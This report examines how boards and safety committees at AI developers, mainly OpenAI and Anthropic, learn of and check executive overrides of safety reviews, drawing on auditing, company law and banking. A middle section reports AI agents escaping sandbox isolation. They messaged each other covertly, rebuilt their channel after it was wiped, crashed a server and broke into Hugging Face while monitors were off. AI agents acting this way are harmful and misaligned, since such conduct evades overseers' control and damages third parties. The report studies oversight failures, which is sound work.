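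Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy through an anonymous channel, according to Anthropic's summary of its voluntary commitments. The company also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety concerns. A bypass would be a breach of the policy, so on paper the anonymous channel covers misconduct by executives as well as other staff. Its value against a chief executive depends on who reads the reports and whether that person can go to the directors.

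The Trust has attracted more attention, especially since 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to prepare to sell shares to the public. The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees, and its single Class T share allows it to elect and remove a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. To remove him against the directors' wishes, they would have to replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to act.

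That threat is powerful but slow, so it is badly suited to stopping a release next week. The trustees also need to know about a bypass before they have any reason to replace a director. The power to elect directors does not by itself give them information about a particular model, and they are further from the company's daily work than the directors are. The rule on marginal risk is valuable partly because it requires the company to bring some decisions to the Trust before acting.

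KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. One of them, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on its nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors for that role, but it exempts "controlled" companies. Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over the board, so the Trust, though designed to make the board more independent, has made it easier for an executive to help choose its members.

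Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He may be referring to a separate class of shares that will give employees other than the founders votes on limited matters. He also regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right about the votes, trustees who confronted a popular chief executive could face the same problem as OpenAI's directors in 2023, when most of the staff sided with Altman.

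The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL reports that its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry whose regulators demand evidence before a product goes on sale. Neither man has Kolter's or Christiano's background in AI research, so they probably depend more on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers to explain test results.

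| Question | OpenAI's framework, 2023 | OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Attorneys general's terms, 2025 | Anthropic's rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive or a delegate | The SSC has an "effective approval right", whose exact scope is not public | Board and Trust must approve if the decision rests partly on marginal risk |
| Who hears, and when? | Directors receive the SAG's cases along with executives, and a monthly report | SSC has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports | SSC's chair receives what the PBC's directors receive | Risk Reports give the company's reasons; outsiders review them |
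| Can directors reverse the decision? | Yes | Yes | SSC can halt a release even if it meets the thresholds | The Trust can replace a majority of directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive |
| Must anyone report an override? | No separate duty, but documents sent to directors should reveal an overruling | Employees may report violations; no duty to tell directors | No | Employees may report violations anonymously |
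| What staff and records can directors use? | Preparedness team's reports; independent audits on request | Records of the SAG's reasoning, if directors ask | The PBC's employees and research; no staff of the SSC's own required | A two-member board committee; outside reviewers' findings |

### How the wider industry scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one by the end of 2025. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They turned practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with their reasoning and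 quotations from the framework.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% on governance, which includes decision-making, audit and oversight by the board. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best mark achieved on each criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with 54% on treating risks and 39% on analysing them. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another. The researchers suggest that one reason for the higher governance score is that governance can borrow from established practice in other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks do not exist yet.

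Two of the governance criteria bear directly on executive overrides. One is whether the company has a senior executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues credit none of the other eight companies, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with such a role. A risk officer may still depend on the chief executive for their job, so this criterion measures whether somebody is responsible for the rules more than whether that person could enforce them against the chief executive.

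The other criterion is internal audit, on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero. An internal audit team could routinely compare releases with reviews. Without one, a director has to ask managers for the lists of releases and reviews, and probably for help reading them.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, leaves release decisions to executives. OpenAI's rules make clear that the chief executive decides, but across the industry the researchers often found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. They also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps like pausing development. It is hard for a director to accuse an executive of breaking a rule that only required him to consider something.

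The scores have limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They show whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and assigning them required judgment. A company's score therefore depends on what it wrote down, even if its practice is much better or worse. The study covered only the frameworks, so OpenAI presumably got no credit for the powers in its agreements with the attorneys general. It also came out before Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's 2026 framework.

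Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need change logs to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a change log, but the log did not mention that the monthly report to directors had been dropped. Readers therefore have to compare the old and new versions to find out what a board has lost.

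## How OpenAI's board safety committee has worked since 2024

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its power to delay releases at least twice, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. His few sentences on this are the best public evidence of how the committee acts. There is much less evidence about what the committee is told. In the two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's staff saw several signs that AI agents were escaping their controls. Nobody outside the company appears to know whether anyone told the committee about these signs before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

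### The delays that Kolter described

Kolter told the court that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its "final review", which had delayed the model too, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony from the trial transcript in a September assessment of OpenAI. The campaign had criticised the company's restructuring but found the testimony encouraging.

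The phrase "final review" suggests that some models are not released until the committee has reviewed them. If so, an unanswered question is enough to hold up a release, and the committee's role in practice is closer to approving releases than a mere power to delay them would imply. An executive in a hurry would have to answer the question truthfully, give a false answer, or release the model before the committee had its answer, and the members would notice an early release.

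In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the two models or explain why the committee wanted more time. OpenAI had not provided those details by September, and outsiders do not know whether any executive wanted to go ahead on schedule.

The lack of pushback is hard to interpret without that last fact. If the committee asks for two more weeks of testing on a model whose engineers are already three weeks behind, the chief executive loses nothing by agreeing. His agreement would be much stronger evidence of the committee's influence if it asked him to hold back a finished model days before a rival's launch. Members might also avoid asking for delays that they expect executives to resist, in which case the lack of pushback would partly reflect their own caution.

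As chair, Kolter had a reason to present the committee as effective. But he testified under oath, and the committee's records would presumably contradict a false claim about formal requests. His testimony is decent evidence that executives did not overrule those requests. It can't rule out that they bypassed the committee, because he could only describe models he had heard about.

### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

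OpenAI's researchers later worked out that agents had begun using an internal message board on 12 May, the day Kolter testified. The agents were working on unrelated tasks in separate sandboxes and should not have been able to reach each other. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed the messages as early as May but did not understand their significance.

On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Rebuilding the crashed service had, as a side effect, wiped the message board the agents used to communicate, but they found another way to communicate three days later.

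Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI took about a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July.

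The table shows where a reporting rule could have involved the SSC in these events. The rules in the third column are illustrative, and the last column gives the number of days until the first actions that Hugging Face recovered.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Rule that could have sent word to the SSC | Days before 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages | Report every failure to keep agents apart, even an unexplained one | 39 to 58 |
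| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a cyber evaluation | Report every decision to continue a test after a security alert | 12 |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Report any damage a model does to company systems | 5 |
| 7 July | The evaluations were about to resume | Get the committee's consent before restarting a test that caused damage | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion | Report outside attacks that company models might have caused | None |

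OpenAI may have told the committee at one or more of these points, but there is no public evidence either way. The company has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response.

A rule that applied in May would have given directors the most time, but they might have learned little from it. The team that saw the messages did not understand them, and a part-time director reading a summary could easily have done worse. A rule about restarts looks more practical, because restarts after serious damage should be fairly rare, and by then the test has already stopped and someone has to decide to begin again. The rule would need to require the directors' consent. With only two days left before the attack, they would probably have read a notice too late if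 it had waited for their next meeting.

The reports that OpenAI promised the committee in 2024 might also have helped, depending on how often they came. A monthly report at the end of May could have mentioned the message board. A quarterly report at the end of June could have covered both the message board and the responders' advice, if its writers thought either was worth including. The promised briefings on major releases would have been less useful, because this was a test and one of the models had not been released.

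OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so no automatic alerts were available. Any warning to directors would have had to come from someone who noticed a problem and thought it serious enough to pass on.

There is no public evidence that the intrusion involved an executive override, such as an executive skipping a required review, misreporting its result or rejecting its advice. Responders had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop, so whoever resumed testing in July may have believed that the security staff were comfortable with it. The closest thing to an override is how top executives answered the two employees who had warned them about poor monitoring.

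The episode is still a useful test of whether news reaches the SSC. Staff had no obvious reason to hide a crashed server from directors. If the committee didn't hear about it anyway, it would be even less likely to hear about a release that a chief executive wanted to conceal. If the committee did hear about it before 7 July, the problem was how its members responded, which another reporting channel would not have fixed.

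### California's allegations

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape and failed to follow its own policies. No court has tested the claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which he filed on 16 November 2026 against both OpenAI's business and the nonprofit whose board the SSC belongs to. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

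International Business Times UK noted that OpenAI had by then publicly reported 27 of the 80 incidents. Not all 80 were successful attacks, and some may have been trivial. It is unclear whether directors had the full list. If they knew only what OpenAI had published, they knew of about a third.

The complaint also describes the escape of 20 September, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced in August already applied, the run continued for about four times as long as allowed. Nobody may have read the alert, or someone may have read it and let the run continue. It would be an override only if someone senior enough had read the alert and let the run continue.

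OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack. He told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta, but the complaint alleges that the company obstructed the investigation and handed over very little.

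### Who decided the pauses and releases of 2026

In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra models, restarted its largest training run, began releasing GPT-6 Astra, again paused work with its most capable models after the September escape, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The public record does not show whether executives, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC made any of these decisions.

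OpenAI's August announcement, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, uses "we" both for the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level and for the security requirements that followed. Under OpenAI's usual rules, the SAG would have assessed the finding, executives would have decided what to do, and the SSC could have required something stricter. OpenAI probably followed these rules, but it has not confirmed this.

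In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). He probably supported the slowdown by then, but the announcement doesn't show whose idea it was. If the committee had required a pause, it might well have let him announce it as his own decision to avoid embarrassing him.

If the SSC had ordered a pause, OpenAI would have had some reason to credit it publicly, because two attorneys general were watching whether the committee worked. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that the committee did not order one. But the company was also planning to sell shares to the public, and it might not have wanted investors to read that part-time directors had stopped its most valuable project.

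The committee's view would be most interesting on the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not yet revised its Preparedness Framework for models at the Critical level, and Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of taking them from an existing standard. OpenAI did describe specific protections, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model.

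The SSC could have insisted on the revised framework before the release. It may have considered this and decided that the protections were good enough, which would be a legitimate judgment. It may also never have discussed the question, or executives may not have brought the release to it. These three possibilities have very different implications for whether the committee can check an executive, but outsiders can't tell from the release which one occurred.

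The known objections to GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's researchers. Executives may have listened to their staff, in which case the committee would not have needed to intervene.

Some decisions that affect safety also come long before release. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Astra used a technique that made the model more capable and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Not For Private Gain treats this as a rumour. If it is true, OpenAI had to choose the technique before or during training, and a committee that first examined the model at its final review could have reversed the choice only by asking for an expensive rebuild. The committee would have had far more influence if it had known about the choice while OpenAI was making it.

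### Part-time members and no known staff

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the business. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run its operations, and in early September it still had no chief executive of its own. The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The agreement governing that support is secret, so OpenAI may be providing help that outsiders cannot see.

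Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest to answering this criticism at the trial. A lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, and said that the public benefit corporation (PBC) was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". This is a reasonable answer about research, because a second research team would duplicate much of the first team's work. It is less satisfactory as an account of oversight, because any employees the committee borrows from the PBC still depend on the PBC for pay and promotion.

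Even a small staff would greatly increase the time available for the committee's work. If each of five members gave the committee two days a month, they would have ten working days between them to cover every model, incident and policy at a company with thousands of employees. One full-time assistant would add about 20 days, tripling the total. These figures are invented, but part-time directors at most companies could not give much more than two days a month.

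### The two boards and Paul Christiano

In early September 2026, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, which are both OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six directors, including Altman, with commercial ties to the company or its market.

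Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC on 9 September. He is only an observer on the PBC's board, as Raj wrote in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, so his appointment meets the attorneys general's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a harsh assessment of the company's first year under the agreement, accepts this, though it calls the appointment the bare minimum and notes that it came about six weeks before the deadline.

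Two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the PBC's board. The share was one in eight before July and one in ten after Vélez and Vince joined. Christiano's arrival changes the committee more than the board. If the committee's other members are the same as in 2024, two of its five members now serve only the nonprofit, and they would need one more vote for a majority.

One of the other three, Adam D'Angelo, has business interests that a delay might affect. He runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists him, along with Altman and Brockman, as owning a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. There is no evidence that these interests have influenced his decisions on the committee, and in 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, even though Altman had far more power over OpenAI's business than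 any customer.

Christiano joined the committee about a week after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so he had no vote on that release. He was a member by the time of the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but his part in those decisions, if any, is not public. He also advises the US government on technology, which presumably limits his time for committee work.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, so he does not appear to have joined out of confidence in the company. California's complaint contains his warning almost in full, but attributes it to current and former employees.

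Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but his own committee is difficult to judge that way. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, which the PBC must publish under its agreement with the attorneys general, would be a good place to start. It had not appeared by early September, and the first anniversary of the restructuring was due in late October.

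Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain when the SSC had delayed a model, how executives had told it about incidents, and how much money and staff it had. The campaign also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so an executive could sincerely believe that a military contract was outside the committee's remit even if its members disagreed.

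### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let staff discuss safety openly with outsiders.

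Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI abilities and that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning, over several months, that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

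Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, as described in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive. All three denied being the source of The Information's report about OpenAI's less monitorable designs.

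OpenAI gave a different reason for firing the three researchers. On 1 October it said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the researchers that monitoring was important. They did not describe the breach, saying that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

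Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher might break a rule about sensitive information while doing what he thought was his job, and a manager might punish a breach that she would have forgiven in a less troublesome employee. To judge this, someone would need to see what the researchers shared, which rule it broke, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same, all of which the directors could request.

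Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The researchers did not name those board members, who would know whether this is true. If so, safety staff had direct contact with directors in 2026, and management then dismissed some of the staff who had it. OpenAI's statements came from the company and its research leaders, not the SSC, so it is unclear whether the committee looked into the dismissals before or after they happened.

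Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave under suspicious circumstances. She may have meant Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, two safety researchers whom OpenAI reportedly fired in 2024 over alleged leaks (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's 2023 dismissal gave employees no way to share information confidentially. An employee who knew this history could reasonably hesitate to take a concern to a director, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal.

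The number of employees who now hesitate to speak up is unknown. According to the three researchers, nearly 400 employees had signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, which means many were willing to speak up before the dismissals. Suppose that 10% of quarters contain an override, and that fear reduces the share of overrides staff report to directors from half to a fifth. The chance that a quarter without a report contains an override then rises from 5.3% to 8.2%, while the directors see only that fewer reports are coming in.

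One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, did not come true. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR among four organisations that would examine its systems from inside. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the organisations' access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

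## Evidence from auditing, company law and banking

Auditors have long faced a problem like the one OpenAI's directors have with safety reviews, because the executives they audit also run the controls meant to catch errors and fraud. For example, a company might require two people to approve every large payment. A clerk who wants to cheat has to get around that rule, but a finance chief can tell the clerk to ignore it. Accountants call this management override of controls.

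### Why auditors presume the risk in every company

The power to override controls puts managers in "a unique position" to commit fraud or hide its effects, according to *Management override*, guidance from the British accountants' institute ICAEW. Better controls don't remove this risk, because they mostly restrain people who can't override them.

The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to presume a risk of management override in every company. Ciferi's *What is management override of controls?*, a glossary entry, describes the presumption as non-rebuttable, so an auditor cannot drop it even if the chief executive seems honest. In the United States, the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, also has a standard that sets out specific responses to override.

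Presuming the same risk at every company makes awkward questions easier to ask. An auditor can ask to see every entry the finance chief made personally without accusing anyone, because she asks all her clients for the same thing. OpenAI had no such routine when Helen Toner asked for the records of the GPT-4 enhancements, so a director in her position could easily have seemed to be calling Altman a liar.

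Auditors look for override in a company's journal entries, the individual records from which it builds its accounts. A company may have millions of entries, so auditors pick out unusual ones, such as an entry that someone senior typed in by hand on the last day of the year. Suppose a company is $3 million short of its sales target on 30 December, and the next day a $3.1 million sale appears with no customer's name. The auditor would ask who entered it and then request the contract.

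They also review estimates for bias. A company has to estimate, for example, how many of its customers will never pay, and an executive can shade the answer without breaking any rule. Each estimate may look reasonable alone, so the auditor compares earlier estimates with what later happened and checks whether the errors lean one way. If errors were equally likely to fall on either side and unrelated to each other, the chance that ten in a row would all flatter the company is 1 in 1,024. (Real estimates often share assumptions, about the economy for instance, so a run of ten is less damning than that.)

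Auditors must also look into the business reasons for significant unusual transactions. If a company sells a warehouse in December and buys it back in January at nearly the same price, the sale may have been made only to improve the December accounts. Auditors must then consider whether the risk of override calls for further tests.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote *Management override of internal controls* (2005) for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and audits. Its subtitle calls override "the Achilles' heel of fraud prevention". The guide advises committee members to stay sceptical and to discuss among themselves how an executive at their company might commit fraud. It also urges them to build sources of information beyond senior management, including internal auditors, key employees and a well-run whistleblowing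 channel.

A safety committee could hold the same discussion in an afternoon, asking how the chief executive could get a model to customers without the committee's knowledge and who would notice. OpenAI's 2023 framework includes two hypothetical cases, but in both the executives agree with their advisers.

### Who the fraud cases involved

The best-known count of American accounting frauds supports the auditors' suspicion of top executives. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010) wrote *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* for COSO, a body sponsored by accounting associations. They read 1,759 enforcement releases issued from 1998 to 2007 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and found 347 companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. They compared these companies with similar ones that the SEC had not accused.

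The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the chief financial officer in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%, so it named both in about 48%. An accountant who distrusted the chief financial officer and took the matter to the chief executive would often have been reporting to someone the SEC also named.

Thousands of companies filed accounts in those years that appear to have been fair, so these figures do not mean that most chief executives cheat. The 347 cases are allegations, and in most of them the accused neither admitted nor denied guilt. The SEC has limited resources and may favour cases it expects to win. The cases probably exclude frauds by junior staff that executives themselves caught and corrected, which would raise the executives' share of the cases.

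The comparison of boards offers less support for relying on a committee. Almost every company in both groups had an audit committee, with about three members and nearly four meetings a year. In the 1990s the fraud companies had more managers on their boards, but that difference had disappeared by 2001 to 2004, after the stock exchanges tightened their rules.

Hardly any company lacked an audit committee, so this doesn't show that the committees are useless. It does suggest that outsiders can learn little from the existence of a properly composed committee once every company has one. Beasley and colleagues thought researchers should look instead at how boards set their agendas and how information reaches the members. The same is probably true of AI developers, where outsiders can find out who sits on a safety committee much more easily than what the members have read.

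Outside auditors gave virtually all the companies a clean opinion on their last set of false accounts, and the median fraud lasted 24 months. The companies were also more likely than the others to have changed auditors (26% compared with 12%). Some may have dismissed an auditor who asked too many questions, but auditors may equally have resigned because they distrusted the client. The study cannot show how often auditing works, because it leaves out frauds that audits deterred or stopped early.

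Severe penalties did not prevent the frauds either. At least 80% of the chief executives and finance chiefs left their companies within two years of the SEC's last release on their case. About 21% of the chief executives were indicted in that time, and courts convicted 64% of those indicted, or roughly 13% of all the chief executives. Beasley and colleagues concluded that such penalties may not be a sufficient deterrent. The executives either thought they were unlikely to be caught or did not weigh the odds as simple models of deterrence assume.

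### Blue Bell and the duty to have a reporting system

American company law gives directors their own reason to monitor executives. Under Delaware law, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Lawyers call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 decision. Shareholders bring the suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

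Directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either failure counts as bad faith, which is a demanding standard, and courts have dismissed many claims that directors breached the duty.

One shareholder lawsuit that survived a motion to dismiss concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its products killed three people. The company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers. The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), was unanimous (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). It uses the shareholder's complaint and the board's minutes to set out who knew what.

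Regulators had found problems at Blue Bell's plants from 2009 onwards. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. In January 2014 an outside laboratory reported two suspect results from the Oklahoma plant. The directors met five days after the second result, and the minutes record no discussion of either. In September the head of operations told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well.

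The directors met again on 19 February 2015, a day when the company's own swabs tested positive, and the minutes again contain no mention of listeria. The directors first discussed the problem on 25 February, two days after a limited recall and 13 months after the laboratory's first result.

The laboratory, the regulators and the managers all knew something was wrong, but none of them had a regular way to report to the directors. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, also chaired the board from 2014, so one director was in a position to know. If the complaint is right, he was one of the people who kept the other directors uninformed.

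The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had safety manuals, hired auditors and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly spoke to them about operations. Strine answered that this showed only that managers were following routine rules. If general talk about operations were enough, he wrote, the duty would be "a chimera", since managers mention operations at almost every board meeting. Blue Bell had no committee for food safety, no regular time for it on the board's agenda, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to the board.

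The court also had to decide whether the directors could judge Kruse impartially. A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf without first asking the board has to show reasonable doubt that a majority of directors could decide fairly whether to sue. The lower court had found such doubt about seven directors, but the shareholder needed eight.

The eighth was W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief. Kruse's father had hired him as an assistant and promoted him, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. He had once voted against Kruse on whether to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and the lower court took this as a sign of independence.

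Strine disagreed, because suing someone is a much bigger step than outvoting him. Directors who will refuse a chief executive's request are not always willing to accuse him of wrongdoing. Acting on a misreported safety review may require that accusation, so a record of occasional dissent is weaker evidence than it seems that a safety committee would act.

### Boeing, and what the courts did not require

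Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it, and that managers reported on safety only when they chose to. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, a Delaware judge, let their claim against the directors proceed. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a series of recent cases that followed product-safety disasters.

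Blue Bell made little besides ice cream, so safety was plainly central to its business. Boeing is far larger and more complicated, so Zurn's ruling makes it harder to argue that the duty matters only at companies with one product. JD Supra reported that Boeing's board later agreed to a $237.5 million settlement.

Both courts were ruling on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Neither court therefore found that the directors had done wrong, and the Boeing case settled before a trial could test the allegations.

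The duty is also narrow. Directors have to try to set up a reasonable reporting system, but they have wide discretion over its design and do not have to make it work. Strine cites a suit against General Motors in which shareholders complained, in effect, that the board should have had a better system. The court dismissed the suit, even though the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths.

Another case he cites, *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), is closer to an executive override. Managers had hidden the backdating of stock options from the company's audit committee. The shareholder argued that a properly working committee must have known, and the court dismissed that claim as well. Directors therefore risk liability if they have no reporting system, but the risk is much lower if they have one and an executive lies to them through it.

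The duty therefore probably requires little that OpenAI's directors do not already have. A court could well decide that safety is as central to an AI developer as to an aircraft maker. But OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee and has promised it briefings and regular reports. If the committee receives them, the directors have almost certainly made the required effort, even if every report passes through the chief executive's office. The duty would put more pressure on a board with no safety committee.

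It also works slowly, because these suits follow a disaster. They seek to recover the company's losses, not the victims', so shareholders would have little to sue over if an override endangered the public without costing the company money.

The cases give directors a reason to keep good minutes. Blue Bell's shareholder used his right to inspect company records, and the fact that the minutes didn't mention listeria became evidence against the board. A director who insists on a regular agenda item on safety, and on a written record of what managers say about it, protects himself and makes a later lie easier to prove. The executives may also be liable, since the Supreme Court revived the claims that Kruse and the head of operations had knowingly disregarded the contamination.

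### Risk officers in banks

Banks offer a better test of whether reporting lines matter, because many employ a chief risk officer but differ in whom that officer reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, compared how banks fared in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board of directors had higher share returns and a higher return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. More familiar measures of good governance mostly had either no clear relationship with performance or a negative one.

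Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using facts such as whether the risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher in one year tended to have less tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) the next year. Banks that scored high before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

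Both results are correlations. A cautious chief executive might make fewer risky loans and also let the risk officer report to the board, in which case the reporting line would reflect that caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli use the previous year's score, which makes it less likely that losses were weakening the risk managers, but a bank's underlying culture could still affect both the score and the losses.

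The researchers also measured losses and returns, not overrides. A risk officer who reports to the board might help because directors hear about disputes, or because traders take the officer more seriously. Still, the results agree with what economic theory predicts about information that executives control. They count somewhat against arrangements like OpenAI's, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises executives and its findings need not go to directors.

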